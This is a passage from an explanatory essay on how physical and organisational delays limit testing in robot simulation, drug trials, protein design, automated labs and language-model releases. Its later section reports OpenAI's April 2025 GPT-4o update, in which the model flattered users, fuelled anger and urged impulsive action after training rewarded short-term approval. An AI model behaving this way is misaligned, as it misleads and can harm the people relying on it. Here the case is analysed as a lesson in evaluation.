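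Training purely in simulation has since become more reliable. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes policies trained without real-world data that plugged in cables, moved test tubes and picked single pencils out of a pile, each for an hour without human help. The company chose these demonstrations, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical. But an hour of uninterrupted work is a big advance on two successes in ten. World Labs also randomizes appearance and physics, but it starts from a close copy of the real task.

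### Building the simulator from recordings

There are now two main ways to make such a copy. One is to scan a real scene and put the scan into a physics simulator. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a two-to-five-minute video. Software turns the video into a three-dimensional model that looks right from any angle, and extracts solid surfaces that simulated objects can collide with. Another AI model generates each movable object from a few photographs. A new scene takes under an hour, including less than 20 minutes of human work, whereas matching a simulator's look to reality by hand can take months.

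Recordings can also supply a simulation's physics. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes simulated copies of particular soft objects, built from recordings of them. The lowest correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.897. Engineers can therefore simulate soft objects, at least when they can record the particular object first.

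The alternative is to learn the whole simulator as a world model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. Given an image of the scene and the robot's planned movements, the model generates the video that the robot's four cameras would record. The policy and the model then run in a closed loop, as in Waymo's driving simulations. Nobody has to specify physical properties such as an object's friction by hand. However, nothing in the model guarantees that objects persist or stay solid, and in one example a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

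World models aren't always fast, either. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used one to run 4,186 trials of 30 seconds each. That is about 35 hours of robot time, but it took 100 hours of graphics-chip time, so one chip would have been nearly three times slower than a real robot. The time saving comes from running many chips at once and not needing anyone to put the objects back after each attempt.

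### How well simulated results match real ones

To check a simulator, researchers measure the success rates of several policies in simulation and in reality, then calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the pairs of results lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Jeon and colleagues compared their results with RoboArena, a public ranking based on tests with real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tests another world model on six policies from the same ranking. The main comparisons are:

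| Study | Kind of simulator | Policies | Real tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Scanned scenes with physics | 5 | 600 trials in 6 scenes | 0.83 on average |
| Choromanski and colleagues | World model | 8 | More than 1,600 trials on 5 tasks | Strong on familiar scenes; 0.86 for one policy across four kinds of change |
| Jeon and colleagues | World model | 8 | RoboArena ranking | 0.989 |
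| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | World model | 6 | 90 sessions per policy | 0.983 |

These figures are much better than those for older benchmarks. Jain and colleagues also ran their policies on Libero, a popular hand-built simulation, where nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, even though the same policies ranged from poor to good on real robots.

But a correlation based on five to eight policies can change a lot when researchers add one more. In 2025, Jain and colleagues had found an average correlation of 0.9 with four policies, rather than 0.83. A high correlation is also easier to get when some policies are far better than others, but developers more often need to choose between two versions of the same policy that differ by a few percentage points.

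The tests also differ in difficulty. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received each policy's sequence of actions and generated video of the result. The policy did not have to react to that video, so errors in the images could not affect its actions, as they could in Jeon and colleagues' tests, where the policy did react to it. Jain and colleagues gave their policies some extra training on simulated images before the simulated tests, because small differences in lighting and shadow otherwise disrupted them. The real robots ran the policies without that training.

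Each simulator also handled some tasks poorly. Jain and colleagues tested only rigid objects, and warn that soft objects and complicated contact remain difficult. DeepMind's world model simulated contact involving small objects poorly, and its trials lasted only eight seconds. When the researchers gave the robot unfamiliar objects, every policy did badly, which made the policies hard to tell apart.

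The agreement also may not last as policies improve. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that behaves differently.

### Correct rankings with wrong success rates

Suppose four policies succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time on a real robot, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time in simulation. The simulation ranks the policies perfectly, but every simulated rate is half the real one. The correlation is still exactly 1, because any set of points on a rising straight line has a correlation of 1.

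A simulator can rank policies well despite getting their success rates wrong when its errors affect all the policies in a similar way. DeepMind's simulator ranked the policies well but gave all of them success rates that were too low. One possible cause is that an object vanishes from the video after a good policy correctly picks it up. A scorer that records only success or failure would count this as the policy's failure. To avoid this, Jeon and colleagues had a vision-language model award up to five points for progress and check the video separately for errors.

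Simulator errors can also inflate a robot's success rate. *DreamTrue* (2026) examines world models that show a successful grasp when the robot should have missed. A line fitted to results from an earlier model implies that a policy with a true success rate of 10% would score about 18%, while one at 90% would score about 91%. Worse policies gain more because they have more failures that the model can wrongly show as successes. The improved model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although the "true" rates came from another simulator, not real robots.

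World Labs argues that a useful simulator only has to lead to the same decisions as reality. This is right for choosing which version of a policy to develop further, because a correct ranking is enough. But a factory that wants to know whether a robot will drop one box in a hundred or one in ten thousand needs an accurate drop rate.

Simulation can also find dangerous behaviour even if it misjudges how often that behaviour occurs. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and ran a policy in the world model. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The team then staged both scenes with props and saw the same behaviour on a real robot. A few real trials are enough to confirm a failure found this way, but finding no failures in simulation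 is much weaker evidence that the robot is safe.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

If a simulator's error is consistent, engineers can measure it and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of tests in both settings and many more in simulation only. Their estimate is, in essence,

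real success rate ≈ average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the paired tests.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of several thousand simulated trials. In the paired tests, it succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 58% in simulation. Adding this 12-point correction to the 60% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 72%.

More simulation makes the first average more precise but not the correction, whose precision depends on the number of real tests. In one experiment, Badithela and colleagues tested a policy on 60 real objects and up to 700 more simulated ones. The uncertainty range shrank from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, and simulation cut the number of real tests needed for that precision by over 25%. With a second policy the reduction was a little over 20%, and it stopped growing after about 5,000 extra simulations, even when the researchers ran 50,000.

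Those savings are small for simulators that seem to rank policies so well elsewhere, because this method needs a different kind of correlation. The simulator has to predict which objects and starting positions will give one policy trouble, not just which policy is better on average. Those correlations were 0.72 and 0.59. In another test, Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position, so the real results varied less. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation saved nothing.

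If simulated and real scores vary by the same amount, and simulated trials are unlimited, the method needs roughly 2 × (1 − r) times as many real trials as testing without simulation, where r is the correlation between paired results. At a correlation of 0.5, simulation doesn't reduce the number of real trials needed. At 0.9 the developer needs a fifth as many, and at 0.99 a fiftieth. Better simulators could therefore greatly reduce real testing, but the largest reductions require them to predict individual trials almost perfectly. That is especially difficult with robots, because the same robot starting from the same position can succeed once and fail the next time.

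### What a fleet of robots can shorten

When simulation falls short, a developer can collect real experience faster by using more robots. To match the 13,000 years of simulated practice behind the Rubik's Cube hand, 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would need more than 15 years, and 10,000 robots about a year and a half. That is hardly practical for one task, so robots that learn in reality need to learn from much less experience.

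It helps to start from a model that already recognises objects and understands instructions. DeepMind built its robot policies on such a model and trained them on demonstrations that people gave by remotely controlling a fleet of two-armed robots over 12 months. When robots learn from demonstrations, the supply of operators limits the fleet as much as the supply of robots does. Robots that practise alone don't need operators, but someone or something still has to judge each attempt, put the objects back and repair what breaks.

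Testing is easier to spread across a fleet of robots than learning is. Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 92% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time takes about 3,200 trials of each, at the usual thresholds for statistical significance and power. If each trial takes two minutes, including resetting the scene, one robot would need almost nine days of continuous work, but 100 robots could finish in a little over two hours.

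Robots learn in rounds, because they have to practise with one version of a policy before engineers can train the next, improved version. Suppose each round needs 10,000 robot-hours of practice, followed by three days to retrain, check and install the policy.

| Robots, each working 20 hours a day | Practice (days) | Retraining and checks (days) | Whole round (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
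| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 3 | 3.05 |

A hundred times as many robots makes each round only 2.6 times faster. More capable AI could shorten the remaining three days, which are mostly computing and analysis, or learn more from each round and so need fewer rounds. Neither more robots nor more capable AI can make a single attempt finish sooner than the task allows. A robot learning to bake bread has to wait for the loaf to bake before it finds out whether it kneaded the dough properly.

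Like road testing, this kind of practice is outside the loop in which AI improves AI. Robotics currently benefits from general AI more than it contributes to it, since DeepMind's policies and its simulator both began as general-purpose models. Slow robot practice would affect that loop mainly if further progress in AI came to depend on robots, for example to build factories and data centres faster than people can.

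Some faults also take time to develop. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 hours, a developer needs about 3,000 hours without a failure, which 100 robots can collect in 30 hours. But if a gear wears out after 800 hours, none of those robots will have run long enough to reveal it. Engineers can speed up some wear by running parts hotter or under heavier loads, but they need evidence from robots that have run for a long time to show that the accelerated test produces the same failures as ordinary use.

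## Biology and medicine: experiments that take their own time

A robot's attempt at a task usually lasts seconds or minutes, and its developers can repeat it all day. Biological experiments are much slower. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, so growing enough of them for an experiment can take a week or more. Animal experiments often take months, and a trial to test whether a drug helps people live longer can take many years.

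Some delays in biology and medicine are physical, because they depend on how fast cells grow, diseases progress and bodies age. Others are organisational, such as the time it takes to recruit enough patients for a trial, get a committee to approve the plan or get access to a busy machine. More capable AI could reduce the organisational delays a lot but the physical ones much less, so it matters how much of the total delay each accounts for.

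### A drug's path from candidate to approval

A drug candidate is a molecule that has done well enough in cells and animals for its developer to try it in people. The American trade association BIO analysed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and found these averages:

| Stage | Main question | Average time | Candidates that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | What dose is safe in a small group? | 2.3 years | 52% |
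| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large group, compared with a placebo or existing treatment? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Does the evidence justify selling it? | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Whole path | | 10.5 years | 8% |

About 13 candidates enter human trials for each one that reaches the market. The length of a trial depends on both how long patients take the drug and how long it takes to recruit them. Patients join gradually, so a trial in which each person takes the drug for six months can easily last three years.

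Rentosertib, a treatment for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows where AI has saved time so far. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose which protein to block and to design the molecule that blocks it, and had a candidate in about 18 months. In a phase 2a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients took a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while the placebo group's average fell by 20 millilitres. Each group had fewer than 20 patients and the margins of error overlapped, so the result is promising but far from proving that the drug works.

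About three years passed between the first human dose and that result, although each patient in the phase 2a trial took the drug for only 12 weeks. Much of the delay was therefore organisational. The next stage requires a longer minimum period of observation, because phase 3 trials for this disease usually follow patients for a year to see whether their lung function declines more slowly.

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence of how much organisational delay a determined effort can remove. Developers overlapped the trial phases, and governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, discusses the vaccines in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on what very capable AI could do for the world. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and argues that about two months would have been enough.

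Two months would have been a very tight schedule for Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine trial. More than 43,000 volunteers received two injections three weeks apart, and the researchers then had to wait for some of them to catch the virus. The final analysis rested on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. Those cases accumulated within months because the virus was spreading so widely. For a rare infection, the same trial would have needed years or far more volunteers.

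Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the statistics support this. Suppose half the patients in a trial receive a drug that multiplies their death rate by h. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual standard of proof, the researchers need to observe roughly

deaths = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln h)².

A trial needs about 630 deaths to detect the effect of a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth (h = 0.8), but only about 65 if the drug halves it. If 100 patients in the trial die each year, the first takes more than six years and the second about eight months. Better drugs would therefore shorten even the physical part of a trial, but they would not make rare side effects easier to find. Ruling out a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients however well the drug works, and if the harm appears after five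 years, it also takes five years.

### Protein design

Before any trial, researchers need a molecule that does something useful. Computation has already replaced a lot of the laboratory work in finding one, especially for proteins, the chains of amino acids that fold into the working parts of a cell. Researchers commonly want to design a binder, a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, perhaps to block it. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early design campaigns screened 10,000 to 100,000 candidates to find binders, whereas recent methods need only tens or hundreds.

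In Shanehsazzadeh's own experiment at Anthropic, Claude models received a list of targets and a long protocol for running a campaign. In sessions of 24 or 48 hours, they chose where on each target to bind, installed and ran specialist design software, and ranked 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, and Claude found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Of the designs it ranked first, 49% bound. The computing budget was $10,000 per target.

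In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 devised the three-dimensional shapes, while specialist models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound their targets, compared with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist design model. The comparison is loose because some targets are much harder than others. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 hits for one of OpenAI's five targets and one for another.

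Starting from a protein that already works is easier. In a second test, GPT-6 models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound.

These hit rates change how many designs a project needs to test. If each design has a 27% chance of binding, ten designs give a 96% chance of at least one success. At 10.9%, reaching a 95% chance takes 26 designs, and at one in 10,000 it would take about 30,000. The calculation assumes that designs succeed or fail independently, which is too optimistic for difficult targets such as MBP, a bacterial protein that none of Claude's designs bound.

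A laboratory still has to make and test the proteins. Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders* reports that this took less than three weeks for 1,260 designs. A laboratory can make and test many proteins in parallel, so a higher hit rate saves more money than time within one round. It saves time mainly when it makes a second round unnecessary. As oaoage points out, researchers who want to turn a binder into a drug must also find out whether it binds to other things, is stable, has the intended effect and is safe.

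### Why cells are harder to predict

Researchers can know that a molecule binds its target without knowing how a cell will respond. Several groups have therefore trained models to predict what happens when someone switches a gene on or off. If the predictions were good enough, researchers could simulate millions of changes and test only the best ones in the lab.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven such models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Some had learned from measurements of millions of cells. The first test used data from an experiment on a line of leukaemia cells, in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs together. The models trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted how changing the remaining pairs would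 affect the activity of other genes.

The main competitor was simple addition:

activity after changing A and B = activity after A + activity after B − activity in untouched cells.

If a gene's activity is 10 in untouched cells, 14 after changing A and 11 after changing B, the predicted activity after changing both is 15. The researchers did this addition with logarithms of the measurements. All seven models had larger errors than this sum, which used no data on pairs. Addition cannot predict which pairs have an effect different from the sum of their separate effects. The models were no better at identifying these pairs than a rule that always predicts no change.

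The second test covered genes that had not been altered in any of the training experiments. No deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that used the average result across those experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cell lines, but other groups reached similar conclusions. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), working at the drug company Pfizer, found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models. In *Systema*, a comparison on ten datasets, averages also did about as well as established models.

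Results for later models are more mixed. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* presents a model that pools data from many kinds of experiment, and reports that it predicts better than two of the models in the earlier comparison. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, notes that large models do beat simple ones on the measures used in some newer benchmarks, but concludes that "the jury is still out". A model that does better on some measures may already help biologists choose what to test first, but it is still far from able to replace the tests.

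Much of the difference between proteins and cells comes from the data. Structural biologists have spent decades measuring the positions of atoms in proteins and depositing the results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. It can hold hundreds of structures for a single protein, according to Asimov Press' *How to Design Antibodies*. NVIDIA trained one of the design models that Claude used on more than a million measured and predicted structures. The measurements are also useful for predicting whether two proteins fit together, which depends largely on their shapes.

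No such archive exists for cells. The usual measurement counts the RNA copies of each active gene and destroys the cell, so biologists can't measure the same cell before and after a change. The result also depends on the type of cell and how long after the change they measure it. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which makes roughly 200 million possible pairs, and the experiment above covered 124 of those pairs.

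Most of the available cell data are also the wrong kind. Large collections record cells as they are, so they show which genes tend to be active together but not which one causes the other to change. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training first on these collections helped only slightly, while training first on another set of gene-altering experiments gave the best predictions. The obstacle may therefore shrink as laboratories run more such experiments.

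### A laboratory run by GPT-5

AI can also speed up the experiments themselves. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory. They wanted to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of burst bacteria in place of living cells. The recipe has dozens of possible ingredients whose effects depend on one another.

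GPT-5 proposed recipes for plates with 384 wells, and software checked that robots could carry them out. The robots mixed the ingredients, let the reactions run for about 20 hours and measured how brightly the wells glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes and designed the next batch. Six rounds over six months tested 29,527 recipes. The best one cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

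Besides loading the machines, Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols, reformulated ingredients that the machines were dispensing unevenly, and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. After the third round, they improved the bacterial extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a new paper describing the record-holding recipe. Performance jumped in the next round, but because so many things changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the jump came from GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the work covered only one protein in detail and that the laboratory still needed experienced operators.

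The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, but a single reaction took only 20 hours. Even if some plates had to wait for others, the chemistry was a small part of the delay. Six rounds of reaction time alone would take five days, so better automation could make this kind of laboratory many times faster. The gain would be much smaller for three-month experiments on mice, where removing 20 days of preparation would shorten each round from about 110 days to 90.

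The fast test also had a drawback. Wells let the robots try thousands of recipes, but reactions get less oxygen in wells than in the larger tubes used to set the earlier record. Of the six best recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the two with the lowest yields in wells were the cheapest per gram in tubes. A search that kept only the highest yields in wells would have discarded them.

### Amodei's argument about serial experiments

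In his essay, Amodei asks what happens to research when intelligence is no longer scarce. In economics, the marginal return to labour is how much more a business produces if it adds one worker and changes nothing else. An air force with too few planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence in the same way. Its marginal returns fall once something else is in short supply, such as data or the time experiments need.

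Time limits are clearest when researchers can't design one experiment until they know the result of the one before. Suppose that finding a cure takes eight such rounds of animal experiments, each lasting three months. The project then takes at least two years, however quickly researchers think between rounds. Running a thousand other projects at the same time doesn't shorten this one. Greater intelligence can help only by reducing the number or length of the rounds, and Amodei expects some of both to be "irreducible".

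Amodei still expects enormous progress. The essay attributes most advances in biology to a small number of discoveries, often new tools for measuring or altering living things, and argues that many of these discoveries don't depend on one another. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see what they could do with it. The example shows that a lack of ideas can also cause long delays, though hindsight makes it look stronger than it is, because nobody counts the other bacterial curiosities that led nowhere.

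Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He thinks a hundred years of progress in one year is much less likely, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. These limits apply to science outside AI. In a passage of the essay quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects AI itself to keep getting smarter quickly. Slow trials delay cures but not the next AI model, because training a better model doesn't normally require waiting for a cell to divide or a patient to recover.

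### Ways to need fewer experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to be extremely dangerous, think such limits are weaker than they look. In answering *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* on their book's website, they accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argue that thinking can often replace experiments or make them quicker.

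A better reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer. It may find a faster, equally reliable test, or run many quick, less reliable tests side by side. It can combine several experiments into one and separate the results afterwards, or build equipment that works faster. One suggestion is to order a single bacterium that makes every drug on a list, so that the laboratory doesn't have to synthesise each drug separately. When several theories remain possible, it can build something that works whichever is true.

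Their example of people working on their own bottlenecks is the Human Genome Project, an effort to read all human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished $300 million under budget, and researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years with better methods and equipment. That supports the claim that a slow stage can become very fast. But the whole project still took 13 years, because people first had to develop the better methods. Reading DNA is also unusually easy to speed up, since machines can read millions of fragments at once and nobody has to wait for a disease to develop. Even so, the 2003 version left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches, which researchers completed only in 2022 with newer machines.

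Yudkowsky and Soares's other main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say it went eight years without a test on new data, until astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919. They argue that the delay did not hold up any real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

The history is a little different, and partly helps their case. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight, but by only half the correct amount. A German expedition tried to measure the effect at an eclipse in 1914, but war broke out and Russia detained the astronomers. Einstein corrected the prediction without an eclipse result when he finished the theory in 1915, so thinking did replace an experiment. But anyone who had treated the 1911 argument as settled would have been wrong.

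The example is also favourable because Mercury's orbit is simple enough to calculate precisely and astronomers had tracked it for generations, so a small discrepancy was enough to expose Newton's error. Amodei's counterexample is modern particle physics, which has plenty of ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. Biology usually has too little data as well, and it studies more complicated systems. The measurements behind the cell models, for instance, don't cover most combinations of genes.

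Old data can still save years in medicine. Some people inherit a faulty copy of a gene called PCSK9, and doctors noticed that they have low cholesterol and few heart attacks. These people had in effect spent decades on a drug that blocks the protein the gene makes, so drug companies had good reason to expect such a drug to work. The companies still followed more than 27,000 patients for about two years to show that one of these drugs prevented heart attacks, since a drug given in middle age might not act like a gene present from birth.

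Faster tests carry a different risk, because a quick measurement that predicts an outcome well can stop predicting it once treatment targets the measurement. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial found that patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those who didn't.

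Running more tests in parallel helps most when researchers are waiting for enough cases, as in the vaccine trial. Slow effects, such as wear on a robot's gears, take just as long to appear however many tests run at once. Designs that tolerate uncertainty can sometimes avoid the wait. Flu vaccines, for example, protect against several strains because nobody knows months ahead which will spread. However, a patient's body has to cope with every ingredient, including those that turn out to be unnecessary.

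Ageing is the hardest case for all these methods. Transformer gives the example of an AI that has to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow it. Amodei's answer is a reliable biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that would show within months whether a treatment was working. AI could look for measurements that predict a long life in blood samples that hospitals froze decades ago, from people whose later health and deaths are on record. Researchers would still have to give people a drug that improves the measurement and wait to learn whether it also lengthens life, though a large effect would show long before 60 years.

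## Language models in public use: what tests before release miss

A drug trial may take years to show whether a treatment works, but a company that changes its chatbot can have reactions from millions of people by the next day. Of the fields covered so far, language models have the fastest real-world testing. This is also the first field where that testing is partly included in the process by which AI improves AI, because the models that programmers use at work also write code for AI laboratories.

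Reactions that arrive within a day mostly show whether people liked an answer when they read it. It can take months to find out whether advice was sound or code was easy to maintain. Developers therefore also test models before release, using fixed sets of questions, simulated conversations and staged emergencies. These tests vary a lot in how well they predict real use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

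On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode.

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the behaviour to the model's training. OpenAI had refined the model by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and introduced fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early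 assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them, so the thumbs-up data probably made the problem worse.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts and no live users, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model, thought it felt slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company trusted the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions and released the update.

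By Sunday, April 27, after two days of watching early use, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days, compared with eight weeks for Waymo's school-bus fault. OpenAI had an earlier version ready to restore, while Waymo had to find the cause and write a fix.

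The A/B test missed the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether people liked the responses in the short term. Training had pushed the model towards responses that win approval, so users in the test liked them. An unrealistic setting can't explain the failure, since the test involved real people having real conversations. Testing with far more users would only have measured their approval more precisely.

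OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help, but it takes a month to learn whether users are still satisfied after a month. Rewarding an early sign of lasting satisfaction instead of waiting could backfire, as suppressing irregular heartbeats did in heart patients.

OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. The new tests make sycophancy less likely to return, but they do less to catch faults nobody has foreseen, because someone has to think of a fault before writing a test for it. OpenAI concluded that "our evals won't catch everything" and that real use helps it find subtler problems.

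Sycophancy was fairly easy to find because it was common and people could recognise it within one conversation. But if an update made a model's financial advice slightly worse, users might not notice for years.

### Code that passes its tests

Code should be easier to check than conversation because a computer can run it. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an AI agent writes a change to the project's code, and the benchmark runs automatic tests on the result.

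In a real project, a maintainer decides whether to accept a change. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in their normal work, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all from 2024 or 2025.

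Maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore treated a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed those tests.

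Some of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the code or didn't solve the problem.

The tests could also overstate how much a new model improved on an earlier one. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers would have accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's work. Most of the improvement came from changes that passed the tests but were too badly written to accept. Across all five models, test scores rose about ten points a year faster than maintainers' approval rates, though METR considers this weak evidence because it depends on which models are compared.

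METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer normally gets comments and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the untidy changes. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that people often write a test to check one specific change, so it may reject other solutions that work. METR had maintainers review changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found this on only one of them.

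All five models are now out of date, but the gap between benchmarks and real work remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of its own index of AI capabilities.

When tests can't establish that code is good enough, someone has to read it. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms using 300 million records of work, such as code changes and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI at different times, which let the economists separate its effects from general trends. AI agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' output because code review became a bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, a step that isn't sped up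 limits the overall gain, and here that step also slowed down. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

AI review of code may also relieve this bottleneck. How much it helps depends on whether the reviewing model finds the problems a maintainer would find. If it misses the same problems as the model that wrote the code, its approval adds little evidence that the code is sound.

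### How much faster developers work

Counting accepted changes doesn't show how much time AI saves. To measure this, Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomized trial for METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

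The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The trial covered AI tools from February to June 2025. The setting was hard for them because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew the projects well. Becker and colleagues caution that the slowdown may not apply elsewhere or to later models. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed may be the more lasting result, since many estimates of AI's benefits still rely on people's own reports.

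METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. This time AI appeared to save time, but the margins of error were wide enough to include no effect, and METR regards the data as unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

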